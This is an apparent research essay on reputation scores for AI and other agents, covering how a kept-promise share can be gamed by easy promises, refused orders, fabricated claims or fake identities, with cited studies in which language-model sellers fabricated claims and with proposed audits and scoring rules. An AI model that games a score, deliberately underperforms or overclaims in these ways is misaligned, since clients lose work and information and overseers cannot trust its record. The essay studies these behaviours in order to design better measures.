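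The models were also bad at gaming the formula. The researchers told a seller to exploit the forgiven margin, the small amount of lying that the formula doesn't penalise. A seller that calculated correctly would have misled about 2% of buyers without losing a star. The models instead fabricated between 47% and 77% of their added claims, and their reputations collapsed. These were older models, and a newer one might get the calculation right.

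All these sellers were trying to make sales. A seller trying to earn a high star rating would have had no reason to fabricate features, because it could list just the features it had been given and attract only the mistaken complaints that the platform forgives.

### Records among strangers

A record can also sustain cooperation without promises, if agents treat a partner according to how it has treated others. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary repetition, in which the same partners keep meeting and remember what happened. Six models, prompted to maximise their own points, played four games in which every player does better if all cooperate, but each has an incentive not to.

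In the reputation version, agents met new partners every round and saw what each partner had done in its last three. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff if everybody does, the averages were:

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| A single game with no record | 0.07 |
| Same partners, repeated | 0.59 |
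| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 |
| New partners, with their own and earlier partners' records | 0.23 |

The margins of error for the repeated games and the simpler reputation version are about ±0.14, so their ranges barely overlap. Still, the fuller record didn't help, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models handle long histories badly.

Agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no history. A payoff-maximising agent therefore has little reason to build a good record. In theory, either the fuller record or repetition could have supported complete cooperation, so the shortfall came from how the models used the information.

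These six models sustained less cooperation when they relied on a stranger's history than when they had direct experience. The records listed past actions but not whether anyone had kept a promise, and the agents had to interpret the list themselves, so the result doesn't show that reputation fails for AI agents in general.

### The experiment still to run

None of these four studies rewards the score itself:

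| Study | Who chose the promise? | What the agent pursued |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | The experimenters | Payoff from one game |
| *When Agents Lie* | The agent | Payoff in each of ten rounds |
| Yang and colleagues | The agent, in its listing | Sales |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Nobody made one | Points over all rounds |

The Confidence Game similarly told the model in its experiment to maximise earnings, and the dishonest sellers in *Agent Bazaar* were designed to pass off bad cars as good ones. As one would expect, agents pursuing payoffs or sales mostly broke their promises or overclaimed. The closest example of easy promises in the four studies is the GPT-5.2 agents that promised nothing and gave nothing, but none of the studies was designed to test for easy promises.

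The two-seller example from the start provides most of the setup for such a test. The tester gives a model the role of agent A and tells it that its output varies at random between 0 and 100 units. The tester asks the model for a private plan, then lets it promise "at least *x* units" for any *x* it chooses. The tester then draws the output at random and records the promise as "kept" or "broken". This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, so that the model can't raise its score by making more promises.

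For the reward, pay the agent *x* points when it keeps a promise of *x* units and nothing when it breaks one. Its average earnings per round are *x*(1 − *x*/100), which are highest at *x* = 50. Then add a bonus of *b* points for every promise kept, whatever its size. The best promise falls to 50 − *b*/2:

| Bonus for keeping a promise | Best promise | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 units | 50% |
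| 40 points | 30 units | 70% |
| 80 points | 10 units | 90% |
| 100 points or more | 0 units | 100% |

The agent's output is the same in every row. The bonus only lowers its promises and raises the share of them it keeps. If a model's promises fall as the bonus rises, it is responding to the score. An agent rewarded only through the bonus is a score-maximiser and should promise 0.

Several things other than the score could produce low promises, so the test needs comparisons:

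- A model may simply be cautious. Some agents should therefore play with no record at all, and others with a published record that earns them nothing.
- It may misunderstand the odds. Asking it privately how likely it is to keep its promise would reveal this. The failures with the forgiven margin show why that matters, since a model that can't find the best strategy may look honest.
- Being asked for a plan may itself change what the model promises, so half of the runs should leave the question out.
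- It may hold back from gaming the score if the prompt explains that buyers rely on it. The researchers should vary that sentence too.

A second part would test the acceptance rule for assigned promises. The experimenter would offer each agent an order that it has an 85% chance of completing, tell it that this is the last order of the game, and reward it according to its final smoothed score. Half of the agents would see a record of 7 promises kept out of 8, and the other half a record of 8 out of 8. Their scores would be 0.80 and 0.90, so accepting would raise the expected score by about 0.0045 in the first group and lower it by the same amount in the second. A score-maximiser would accept with the worse record and refuse with the better one, although the order and the chance of completing it are the same. These changes in score are tiny, so the reward should magnify them, perhaps by giving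 1,000 points for each whole point of score. With 100 agents in each group, acceptance rates of 60% and 40% would be nearly three standard errors apart.

Invented units allow exact predictions, but a test with real work would be more convincing. The researchers could give a coding model ten faults to repair, after measuring how many it repairs in similar sets when nobody asks for a promise. If it usually repairs seven but promises to repair at least three, the promise is easy. If it also stops after repairing three, the client loses repairs as well as information because of the score.

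These tests can start with a prompt that tells the model to maximise its score. This is easy to do, but it shows only whether the model can work out the strategy and will use it when prompted. To find out whether a model would learn the strategy without such a prompt, researchers would need to train one on some kinds of task with the score as its reward, then check what it promises on other kinds.

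## Measuring what the score still tells

Someone judging a score already in use can rarely run experiments on the agents it covers. They can still work out how much keeping each kind of promise should change their opinion of an agent, then check whether the record contains the kinds that should change it.

### How much one promise reveals

Suppose a buyer who needs 60 units has one seller's record and knows only that the seller is either agent A, which delivers 60 units 40% of the time, or agent B, which does so 70% of the time. If the buyer assigns the seller a promise of 60 units, B is 1.75 times as likely as A to keep it (0.7/0.4), and A is twice as likely as B to break it (0.6/0.3). These likelihood ratios measure how strongly a kept promise favours B and a broken one favours A.

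Each kept promise multiplies the odds that the seller is B by 1.75, and each broken one multiplies them by 0.5. A buyer who starts with even odds and sees 7 kept promises out of 10 should put the odds that the seller is B at 1.75⁷ × 0.5³, or about 6.3 to 1. After 4 out of 10, the odds are about 6.8 to 1 that the seller is A.

Even a thousand kept promises of 0 units don't change the odds between the two sellers, because both were certain to keep every one.

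| Assigned promise | A keeps it | B keeps it | If kept, favours B by | If broken, favours A by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 | never happens |
| 1 unit | 99% | 99.5% | 1.005 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 10 units | 90% | 95% | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 60 units | 40% | 70% | 1.75 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 90 units | 10% | 55% | 5.5 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

A broken promise is equally strong evidence in every row where it can happen, but sellers rarely break the easy ones. If the seller is B, the odds typically reach 20 to 1 after about 16 assigned promises of 60 units, or about 1,900 of 1 unit.

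### When the weaker seller has the better record

These ratios assume that both sellers make the same promise. Suppose instead that B promises 60 units every round, because buyers need that many, while A promises 0. After ten rounds, A has kept all ten promises and B has typically kept seven, so A ranks first despite being the weaker seller, with a smoothed score of 0.92 to B's 0.67.

A buyer who wrongly assumes that both sellers promised 60 units will be very confident that the record belongs to the wrong seller. On that assumption, ten kept promises out of ten favour B by 269 to 1, but the record is A's.

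One way to measure what a score is worth is to compare buyers who follow it with buyers who choose at random:

| Promises behind the scores | Chance that the buyer gets 60 units |
|---|---|
| Both sellers assigned 60 units, long records | 70% |
| Both sellers assigned 60 units, one round each | about 60% |
| Both sellers choose 0 units | 55%, the same as choosing at random |
| A chooses 0 units, B chooses 60 | 40% |

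In the last row, buyers would do better to ignore the score, although the records still contain information. A buyer who knew how each seller chose its promises would realise that any broken promise must be B's, and would pick the seller with the worse record. When both sellers promise 0, the two records are identical, so background knowledge doesn't help. An assessor can make the first kind of record useful by publishing the size of each promise, but has to collect new evidence to replace the second.

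### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

The two sellers differ only in how much they can produce, but real agents also differ in how readily they game a score. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies what happens when an observer sees one number that depends on both. In the paper, an agent's natural action is what it would do if nobody were judging it, and its gaming ability is how easily it can raise its result above that level. Gaming ability can include a willingness to cheat.

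In an invented example with four contractors, two are weak and would naturally keep 50% of their promises, and two are strong and would keep 70%. One contractor in each pair is willing to lower its promises to raise its score, and does so more as the reward grows.

| Contractor | Nobody uses the score | The score affects a small bonus | The score decides who gets work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, doesn't game | 50% | 50% | 50% |
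| Weak, games | 50% | 55% | 70% |
| Strong, doesn't game | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Strong, games | 70% | 75% | 90% |

When the bonus is small, a client can still separate weak contractors from strong ones with a cutoff of 60%. Once the score determines who gets work, a contractor at 70% could be weak or strong. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that as the stakes rise, or as the score becomes easier to manipulate, it reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action. They also find that showing an agent's actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. A client who has long relied on a contractor's record may therefore find it less useful after a platform starts using the same record to set fees.

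Gaming doesn't always destroy information. If all four contractors gamed equally, their scores would rise by the same amount and keep the same order. The order also survives if better agents can raise their scores more easily. The damage in this model comes from gaming that varies between agents for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Another weakness of a kept share is that it can't go above 100%. The two sellers become indistinguishable even though they game equally, because both reach 100%. In slides on their later work, Frankel and Kartik (2020) mention a separate model in which a limit on the agent's actions causes this kind of loss of information.

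### How much weight to give a gamed score

A reader who knows that agents game a score can give it less weight. The follow-up paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), works out how much less. An agent's observed result is

*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *η* is its natural action, *γ* its gaming ability, *m* how easy the result is to manipulate, and *β* how strongly the reader's decision depends on the result. The reader wants an estimate as close as possible to *η*. The difficulty is that *β* appears in the formula, so agents game more when the reader pays more attention.

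Suppose that gaming ability varies as much as quality, that the two are unrelated, that *m* is 1, and that the reader corrects for the average amount of inflation. The formula then gives:

| How the reader uses the score | Weight *β* | Average squared error, compared with ignoring the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 100% |
| Gives it the full weight it deserved before anyone gamed it | 1 | 100% |
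| Keeps re-estimating the weight until it fits the gamed data | 0.68 | 32% |
| Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 29% |

In this example, a reader who studied the score before it mattered and then trusted it fully does no better than one who never looked at it. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating the score's weight from current data. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the reader should then give the score slightly less weight than the data seem to justify, because this discourages gaming. That is hard to do when readers compete, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores will lose out to banks that don't.

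Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that making a metric more accurate can backfire when rewards follow the agent's estimated quality, apparently because readers trust the metric more, which makes a high score more valuable. It never backfires when the metric is used to allocate a fixed number of places by rank.

### An exam that became more informative

The best evidence against the muddling argument comes from Brazil. *Stakes and Signals* (Reyes, Riehl and Xu, 2024) studies the ENEM, a national school-leaving exam that the government used to compare high schools. Federal universities replaced their own entrance exams with the ENEM at different times between 2009 and 2017, so similar students took the same exam with either low or high stakes.

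Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public school students by about 10%, which fits the suspicion that wealthier families were buying preparation. But the scores also became better at predicting who would stay in college and graduate. The correlations rose by roughly 10% to 30%, and the scores also became more predictive among students on the same college programmes, so better university places don't explain the improvement. (The results for earnings were inconclusive, because the students had only just started work.)

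Reyes and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that private school students had improved across a wide range of skills, with larger gains in skills that tended to predict college results better. Students seem to have learned useful things by preparing for the exam, or at least to have shown whether they were able and willing to learn them.

This doesn't refute Frankel and Kartik, who acknowledge that observers may care about something other than the natural action. But it means an assessor should ask what agents do to raise their scores. A student who studies for an exam learns something, and a seller that repairs an unreliable machine can deliver more, but a seller that lowers its promise from 60 units to 10 doesn't get any better at producing. Higher stakes are therefore much more likely to reduce the information in a kept share than in an exam score, unless somebody else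 sets the promises.

Reyes and colleagues also knew whether students graduated, an outcome the students couldn't redefine. An assessor of promises needs a similar outcome, such as whether buyers received the 60 units they needed.

### Good agents with too much work

A broken promise can also make an agent look worse than it is. A good reputation attracts customers, and an agent with too many customers starts missing deadlines.

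*Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (Yu, 2016) demonstrated this in a simulation with 1,000 clients and 200 workers. Half of the workers produced correct results 90% of the time, and the other half only 10%. Clients rated workers with a version of the smoothed score that counted late work as a failure. In each period, a client chose the best-rated worker it knew 85% of the time and a random worker the other 15%. Each worker could queue at most ten requests, each due within three periods.

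The good workers' scores rose and fell in cycles. A worker with a modest score received a few requests, did them well and gained a better score. Many more clients then sent it requests, the work ran late and the score dropped until those clients left. Although these workers were right 90% of the time, their average score was only about 0.53 or 0.43, depending on whether workers dropped requests that had passed their deadline.

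Yu ran this as a simulation with simple rules, so the averages are weak evidence about any real platform, though the mechanism is plausible wherever people do the work. A client facing a long queue is right to expect late work, but the score reflects how busy the worker was in the past. It is therefore highest after a quiet spell, just before other clients who have read the same score arrive.

Overload mainly affects agents that want business. An agent that maximises its score would turn away extra clients as soon as they threatened its record.

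### Four separate harms

Gaming a score can do four kinds of harm, and better-informed buyers would not put an end to all of them.

| Harm | Example | If the buyer knew what each seller could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Two perfect records leave the buyer choosing at random | The harm disappears |
| Unambitious promises | A promise of "at least 0 units" gives the buyer nothing to plan around, and a seller that controls its output may deliver no more than it promised | The buyer can plan better, but may still receive too little |
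| Hard tasks left undone | B has a score of 0.75 and refuses an order that it would fill 70% of the time | The harm remains |
| Honest risk-takers ranked too low | B promises 60 units and ranks below A, which promises 0 | This buyer chooses B, but others still pass it over |

Frankel and Kartik measure only lost information. In their model, the reader of the score wants an accurate estimate and gives no weight to the harm gaming does to anyone else. That is reasonable for a website that only ranks agents. For a hospital, the harm to patients whom surgeons turn away may matter far more than errors in the ranking, and knowing how good each surgeon is would not get those patients an operation.

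The way the score ranks honest risk-takers can worsen the other harms over time. If B keeps losing orders to A, it has to lower its promises or leave the market, and either way buyers lose the most useful promises on offer.

### Auditing a score in use

Besides the verdict on each promise, an auditor needs its date, its size, the sum of money involved, who set the terms and what the agent delivered, along with a list of the offers the agent refused. Agents have reason to game an audit too once it affects who gets work, so it is best to start with past records, from before agents knew which patterns the auditor would look for.

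An innocent agent can fail any one of the following checks. The innocent explanations differ from check to check, so failing several is stronger evidence of gaming than failing one badly.

#### Compare chosen tasks with assigned ones

The auditor gives every agent randomly chosen tasks of the kind and size that customers need, and compares the results with the agent's record on promises it chose itself. Sellers A and B both have a kept share of 1.0 on their own promises, but on 20 assigned orders for 60 units, A would fill about 8 and B about 14.

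An agent may do worse on assigned tasks than on tasks it chooses because it specialises. A plumber who fails at electrical work does nothing wrong by avoiding it, so the assigned tasks must fall within the work the agent advertises. If the gap disappears on those tasks, the agent was choosing suitable work, but if it remains, the agent was probably choosing easy work.

The same assessor should judge both sets without knowing which is which, since stricter marking of one set would look like worse performance. Universities have this problem with grades. According to *What Does A Grade Mean?* (Gans and Kominers, 2026), ordinary letter grades don't separate a course's difficulty from its marking standards. The assigned tasks should also have consequences for the agents, who may not try as hard on tasks they know don't matter.

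#### Plot promise size over time

If an agent is protecting its score, the promises it makes or accepts should get smaller as the score improves, in line with the acceptance rule. A drop in their size soon after someone starts publishing the score is also suspicious, as with the airlines that lengthened their timetables when they joined the punctuality ranking.

An agent that gamed its score from the start will show no drop in the size of its promises, because they were always tiny. The auditor should therefore compare each promise with what the agent usually delivers as well as with its earlier promises.

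Promises may also shrink because the work has become harder, as it did for airlines on the Los Angeles route. Plotting deliveries on the same chart helps to check this, but deliveries would also fall if the agent stopped work as soon as it had met a low promise. Comparing the agent with others doing similar work is a better check, because a real increase in difficulty should affect them too.

A beginner that has promised too much may also lower its promises because it is learning what it can do. Its promises should then settle at a level where it still sometimes fails, whereas a score-maximiser will keep lowering its promises until it almost never fails.

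#### Look for results just above the promise

When A promises 10 units and can't control its output, the deliveries that keep the promise should be spread evenly between 10 and 100, so only about 6% of them should fall between 10 and 15. If half of them do, A is probably stopping once it has done enough to be marked "kept".

The agent may instead be delivering what people ordered. A baker who promises 10 loaves to someone who wants 10 should deliver 10, so the auditor has to check what the customer asked for. The assessor could also be responsible, by giving the agent the benefit of the doubt in close cases. A second assessor could check for this by reassessing a sample of those cases without seeing the first verdict.

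Agents that can't adjust their results will pass this check even if their promises are worthless. For example, if a seller promises 0 units and its output is random, its deliveries will be scattered across its whole range.

#### Count the refusals

Suppose B receives 100 orders, each for 60 units, accepts two and fills both. Its kept share is 100%, but it has filled only 2% of the orders it was offered. Its real chance of filling such an order is 70%, which is not close to either figure. The auditor can estimate that chance by requiring B to attempt 20 randomly chosen orders that it would have refused.

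Without such a sample, the auditor has to guess what would have happened. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) examines the related problem of using two agents' choices to tell which is better informed. If the outcomes of the options they passed up were visible, a test could simply pick the agent whose decisions brought the higher average benefit in the long run. The paper's negative results depend on those outcomes being hidden.

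Refusing work is often right. The agent may be fully booked, and Yu's overloaded workers would have served their clients better by turning some work away. The agent may also know that it would fail. The auditor can test the first explanation by comparing refusals on busy and quiet days, and the second by using the sample of 20 orders. An agent that refuses on quiet days, and would have filled most of the orders it refused, is probably protecting its record.

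The count should include withdrawn promises and abandoned identities, since these also hide failures. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of this problem in public rankings of AI models, where users compare two models at a time. Because the comparisons are noisy, a company that enters many variants of one model may get a better top rank by luck. Likewise, a seller that keeps 70% of its promises has a 15% chance of keeping at least 9 out of 10. If it makes ten promises under each of five names, the chance that at least one name does that well is 55%. A company may have good reasons to run several services, but the auditor should then examine all their records together.

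#### Separate small sums from large ones

An agent that keeps 98 low-value promises and breaks one of its two high-value ones has kept 99% of its promises. Splitting the record by value gives 100% for the low-value promises and 50% for the high-value ones, but the second figure is based on only two promises.

An honest agent may fail on large orders because they are harder to fill. Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent cheats on half of its large orders. If an honest agent would keep 98% of them, one failure in two large orders gives a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of the suspicion. If an honest agent would keep 80%, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1. The auditor therefore needs to know how comparable agents perform on large orders before drawing a conclusion. It also helps to check whether the agent gained from the failure, since an agent that struggled with a difficult order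 usually loses money on it, while one that cheated keeps the customer's payment.

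## Changing the score so that easy promises stop paying

An audit can show that an agent chooses easy promises, but the agent will keep choosing them as long as they earn it the best score. Complaint-based penalties, like the lost stars in the simulated market, don't help, because a seller that promises 0 units gives nobody anything to complain about. The designer has to change how much a kept promise adds to the score, then work out how the agent will respond to the new rule.

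### Credit for the size of the promise

The simplest change is to give an agent *x* points for keeping a promise of *x* units and none for breaking it, and to publish its average points per round. Agent A then expects *x*(1 − *x*/100) points, so it does best by promising 50 units, which earns an average of 25 points. Agent B expects *x*(1 − *x*/200) points, so it does best by promising 100 units, which earns an average of 50. The better seller therefore ranks first, and neither agent gains by promising 0.

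The designer must resist turning the points back into a percentage. A platform might publish the units in kept promises as a share of all the units promised. But an agent that promises 10 units every round and keeps nine promises in ten scores 90% on this measure, exactly the same as its kept share, because the size cancels out. It therefore goes back to promising as little as possible. (Weighting by size does weaken dilution. Suppose an agent keeps 9 of its 10 promises of 60 units and then 90 promises of 1 unit. Its kept share rises from 90% to 99%, but its weighted share only to 91%.)

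Under the points rule, A and B each break half their promises. A broken promise earns no points but carries no further penalty, so they promise large amounts, and a buyer who relies on a promise of "at least 100 units" will receive less than that half the time. The rule also treats missing by one unit the same as missing by fifty. A seller that promised 50 units and has made 45 earns nothing by handing them over, so it may not deliver them if delivery takes any effort.

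The rule also rewards promises that are unlikely to be kept. Suppose a seller makes 10 units on most days and 1,000 on one day in fifty. Promising 10 units earns it 10 points a round, while promising 1,000 earns it 20 on average, so it promises 1,000 every day and breaks 98% of its promises.

### Credit for what the agent delivers

In the old Soviet system, planners set each enterprise a target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers understated what they could produce. A reform that began in 1971 let the enterprise replace the planners' tentative target with its own and made the bonus depend on both the target and the result. Weitzman (1976), in *The new Soviet incentive model*, worked out what an enterprise should do under this rule. In the language of promises, an agent that promises *x* units and delivers *y* earns

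- β*x* + α(*y* − *x*) if it delivers at least what it promised
- β*x* − γ(*x* − *y*) if it falls short

where α is less than β and β is less than γ. With values of 1, 2 and 5, each promised unit earns 2 points, each surplus unit earns 1, and each missing unit costs 5.

To find the best promise, consider raising it by one unit. If the agent turns out to have that unit, it earns β for it instead of α, a gain of β − α. If it doesn't, it earns β for the promise but loses γ for the shortfall, a net loss of γ − β. The agent should keep raising its promise until the two balance:

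P(kept) × (β − α) = P(broken) × (γ − β)

Since the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives

P(broken) = (β − α) / (γ − α)

So the agent promises the amount that its output has exactly this probability of falling below (a quantile of its output). With the values 1, 2 and 5, the probability is 1/4, so agent A promises 25 units, agent B promises 50, and both keep 75% of their promises.

| Promise | A's average credit | B's average credit |
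|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50 | 100 |
| 25 units | 62.5 | 118.75 |
| 50 units | 50 | 125 |
| 100 units | −50 | 100 |

Both sellers now keep the same share of their promises, so that share no longer helps a buyer choose between them. The size of the promise does help, because a buyer who sees "25" and "50" knows how much each seller delivers at least three times out of four. An assessor who published only the kept share would leave out the information that distinguishes the sellers.

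The designer can choose how reliable promises are by changing the coefficients. Raising γ from 5 to 11 lowers the promises to 10 and 20 units, which the sellers keep 90% of the time. The Soviet rules required γ to be at least 30% above β, and α at least 30% below it. When both gaps are exactly 30%, the enterprise promises its median output and breaks half its promises. Weitzman suggests matching the coefficients to what units are worth to whoever depends on them: β to the value of a unit promised in advance, α to the value of an unexpected extra unit, and γ to the cost of being one unit short. At a conference lunch, a missing meal leaves somebody hungry and an extra one is thrown away, so γ should be high and α close to zero. He found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.

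Weitzman says that the seemingly simpler option of dropping promises and scoring output alone works only where nobody needs to coordinate. A factory manager waiting for parts has to know roughly how many will arrive, and a surplus may be worth almost nothing.

His result assumes that the agent maximises its average credit. An agent that dislikes risk will promise less. If a risk-averse B promises only 25 units, its promises are the same size as A's, but it keeps 87.5% of them instead of 75%. The kept share can therefore also be used to check whether the size of an agent's promises reflects how much it can deliver.

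The figures also change if A can make up a shortfall by working harder. Suppose the extra work is as bad for A as losing 3 points per unit. That is less than the 5-point penalty, so 3 replaces γ in the formula. A promises 50 units and works harder whenever it would otherwise fall short, so it can again have a perfect record, but this time the buyer benefits from it.

The scheme's weak points are timing and measurement. If A may count its stock before promising, it can promise exactly what it has and earn 2 points on every unit, which raises its average from 62.5 to 100. The assessor therefore has to set a deadline for promises early enough for buyers to plan. It also needs units that the agent can't redefine, because a coding agent that earns credit for each fault it repairs has a reason to report one fault as five.

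### Why promises shrink again

Under the Soviet rule, an enterprise earned β for each unit it added to the planners' tentative target. If planners raised the tentative target without raising the basic bonus, the enterprise lost β for each unit of the increase. Planners also tended to look at recent results when setting new targets, so a manager who promised a lot this year could expect a higher tentative target next year, which is known as the ratchet effect.

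Suppose each unit promised in this round raises the starting point for the next by *r* units, and the sellers care equally about every round. With β at 2, each promised unit now carries a later cost of 2*r* points. A's best promise falls from 25 to 25(1 − 2*r*), and B's falls in the same proportion:

| Rise in the next starting point per unit promised | A promises | B promises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 units | 50 units |
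| 0.25 units | 12.5 units | 25 units |
| 0.4 units | 5 units | 10 units |
| 0.5 units or more | 0 units | 0 units |

If half of each promise feeds into the next starting point, the scheme produces the same promises as the kept share did.

Tying the starting point to output is no safer. A surplus unit adds 1 point now but subtracts 2*r* points later, so if *r* is above a half, the seller scores higher by leaving surplus units in the warehouse.

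The reform tried to limit the ratchet by fixing the targets and coefficients for a whole five-year plan in advance. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute but did not remove it, and he left the ratchet out of his calculations because it was "very messy". Snowberger (1977), in a comment on *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, began a two-period analysis in which planners adjust tentative targets to past performance. Grigoriadis states in undated university lecture slides that the scheme failed in practice because of the ratchet, which is plausible, but a line in a lecture is weak evidence for a claim about an entire economy.

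A reputation system can unintentionally create a ratchet effect, in which an agent's good results raise the standard it is judged by later. Clients who once received 90 units may expect 90 from then on, and a platform that rewards "improvement" gives agents a reason to start badly. Comparing an agent with others doing similar work avoids this because its own past results no longer set the standard. The comparison needs enough agents, because two sellers who are each other's only benchmark can both do well by agreeing to promise little.

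### Credit for an accurate probability

An agent can also state how likely it is to succeed, and the assessor can score that forecast. A proper scoring rule gives the agent its best average score when it states the probability it believes. *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms* (Jurca and Faltings, 2007) mentions such rules as a way to pay customers for honest feedback, but they can also apply to the agent's own forecasts.

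The usual example is the quadratic rule. If the agent states a probability *q*, its penalty is (1 − *q*)² if it succeeds and *q*² if it fails. When its real chance is *p*, the average penalty works out at

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The agent controls only the second part, which is zero when *q* equals *p*. An agent that claims an 85% chance when its true chance is 15% adds 0.49 to its average penalty.

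The first part depends on the question, and an agent that picks its own questions will pick ones with certain answers. For agent B the choices look like this:

| B's statement | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| "At least 0 units: 100%" | 0 |
| "At least 60 units: 70%" | 0.21 |
| "At least 100 units: 50%" | 0.25 |
| "At least 200 units: 0%" | 0 |

The first and last statements are both honest and accurate, but neither helps a buyer. The rule makes the agent truthful about whatever subject it chooses, so the assessor has to choose the subject. If every seller must state its chance of delivering at least 60 units, A says 40% and B says 70%, which is what the buyer wanted to know.

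Even then, the penalty measures how predictable the agent is, not how good it is. A seller that never delivers can say "0%" every time and get a perfect score. Worse, B could get the same score by saying "0%" and deliberately delivering nothing.

A bonus of 1 point for each success fixes this. The bonus doesn't depend on what the agent says, so honesty still gives the agent its best average score. An honest agent's average score becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². That is 0.16 for A and 0.49 for B, while an agent that fails on purpose gets 0. Agents now always do better on average by trying, and the better seller scores higher.

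These scoring changes don't work when nobody sees the outcome of a forecast. In the Confidence Game, the user does a task herself when the agent reports low confidence, so the assessor has no result to score the report against. The designer would have to make the agent attempt some of those tasks.

Jurca and Faltings also describe a proof by Braynov and Sandholm that sellers can have reason to say honestly how trustworthy they are if the size of the trade adjusts to what they declare. This would be an attractive alternative to keeping records, but the proof relies on assumptions that are uncommon in online markets, including a price below the cost of producing one more unit.

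### Assigned promises and recorded refusals

If the assessor assigns both sellers a promise of 60 units, they can't improve their scores by promising less, but they can still refuse. Under the acceptance rule, B refuses once its score passes 0.7.

Recording refusals changes this, but the effect depends on how much a refusal counts:

| How the score treats a refusal | The agent accepts a task if its chance of success is |
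|---|---|
| Leaves it out | above its current score |
| Counts it as a broken promise | above zero |
| Counts it as 0.6 of a kept promise | above 60% |

If refusals count as failures, the agent agrees to everything, including work that the client would rather have given to somebody else. Giving partial credit for refusals lets the designer set the threshold for accepting work at the client's break-even point, which is 60% for the engineer in the Confidence Game. This also works for patient agents, because each offer now adds one entry to the record whether or not the agent accepts it. Whatever their records, B accepts the order for 60 units and A refuses it.

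An agent with a poor record can raise its score by attracting work that it intends to refuse, since refusals earn partial credit. If it has kept 3 of 10 promises, its smoothed score is 0.33. Refusing 20 hopeless offers raises that to 16/32, or 0.50. The agent may even make the offers itself. Gatta and colleagues point out that an operator with many easily obtained identities can fake activity as well as ratings.

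A good agent, by contrast, gets less credit for a refusal than for its usual work. To avoid refusing, it can discourage clients before they make a formal offer, by quoting an absurd price or replying a week late. To detect this, the assessor would have to count enquiries as well as offers, and enquiries are harder to define.

Random audits limit this. The assessor picks some of the incoming orders at random, requires the agent to attempt them, and bases the score on those alone, so easy promises elsewhere don't affect it. An agent that can recognise audits does best by working hard on them and neglecting other orders, so the audits should be real orders that look like any other. This is difficult when the agent can refuse ordinary work, because an order it can't refuse is obviously an audit. The assessor can instead let the agent answer first and overrule only some of its refusals. Audits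 of accepted orders then stay hidden until the work is finished, but overruling a refusal still reveals an audit.

Checking everything would solve the problem of recognition, but it would use up resources and delay action. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measured how much of a limited budget language-model agents used to check their teammates. The agents checked reliable teammates less often, then more often again after a failure. In the scenarios with adversity, the agent that was quickest to trust and act always won, and the one that never trusted anybody always lost, almost entirely because of penalties for indecision. The paper concludes that compulsory maximum checking is not a safety policy. How far that conclusion applies elsewhere depends on whether delay does as much harm there as it did in the game.

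### Who decides how hard a task is?

The assessor can adjust scores for difficulty instead of assigning every agent the same task. Suppose a typical agent succeeds at a task with probability *d*. The assessor gives 1 − *d* points for a success and takes away *d* points for a failure, so an agent that succeeds with probability *p* scores *p* − *d* on average. If any agent could keep a promise, *d* is 1 and keeping it earns no points.

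If the typical agent is the average of A and B, an assigned promise of 60 units has a *d* of 0.55, so A expects −0.15 points and B expects +0.15. If the sellers choose their own promises, B promises 100 units, where its lead over the average is greatest, and expects 0.25 points. A can't beat the average on any promise, so it promises 0 units and scores 0. A still makes an easy promise, but doing so no longer puts it above B.

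The score now depends on the estimate of *d*, the task's difficulty. The agent often knows most about how hard a task is, but it has an incentive to exaggerate. The client may understate the difficulty to get a lower price. Past success rates don't depend on anyone's opinion, but an agent can distort them by creating fake identities that fail the task. If real agents succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, ten fake failures lower the success rate from 50% to 25%, and a success by the agent is then worth 0.75 points instead of 0.50.

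Agents can also exploit honest mistakes in the ratings. Suppose 100 tasks are all rated 50%, but any competent agent would succeed 90% of the time on half of them and 10% of the time on the rest. An agent that can tell them apart accepts only the easier ones and earns an average of 0.4 points per task, without being any better at the tasks than its rivals. Ratings that are right on average are therefore not good enough when agents can choose their tasks.

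One way to get better ratings is to pay raters according to how well their reports predict other raters' reports, as Jurca and Faltings describe. Somebody who finds a task hard should expect the next person to find it hard too, so honest reports can earn the most, provided that other people are also honest. This works better for ratings of difficulty than for verdicts of "kept" or "broken". Everyone who looks at a task observes the same difficulty, but a seller can serve one client carefully and neglect the next, so the two clients' honest reports may disagree.

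For those cases, Jurca and Faltings propose letting the seller admit a failure and refund the client before anyone asks for feedback. If the seller claims success and the client disagrees, the seller gets a bad mark and the client pays a small fine, which discourages false complaints. In one equilibrium, the seller always does its best and admits its failures. In others, clients with no good alternative put up with occasional cheating because they would be fined for complaining.

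Collusion is another risk. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) suggests choosing verifiers at random, having others repeat the check when the stakes are high, and tracking how reliable each verifier has been. This tracking gives verifiers a reputation of their own to protect, which they might do by accepting only cases that are easy to judge.

### Credentials and graduated authority

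*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind paper, warns about agents accepting only simple tasks specifically when their completed tasks are recorded in a permanent, tamper-proof ledger. Such a ledger stops an agent from rewriting its history but doesn't affect which tasks it accepts.

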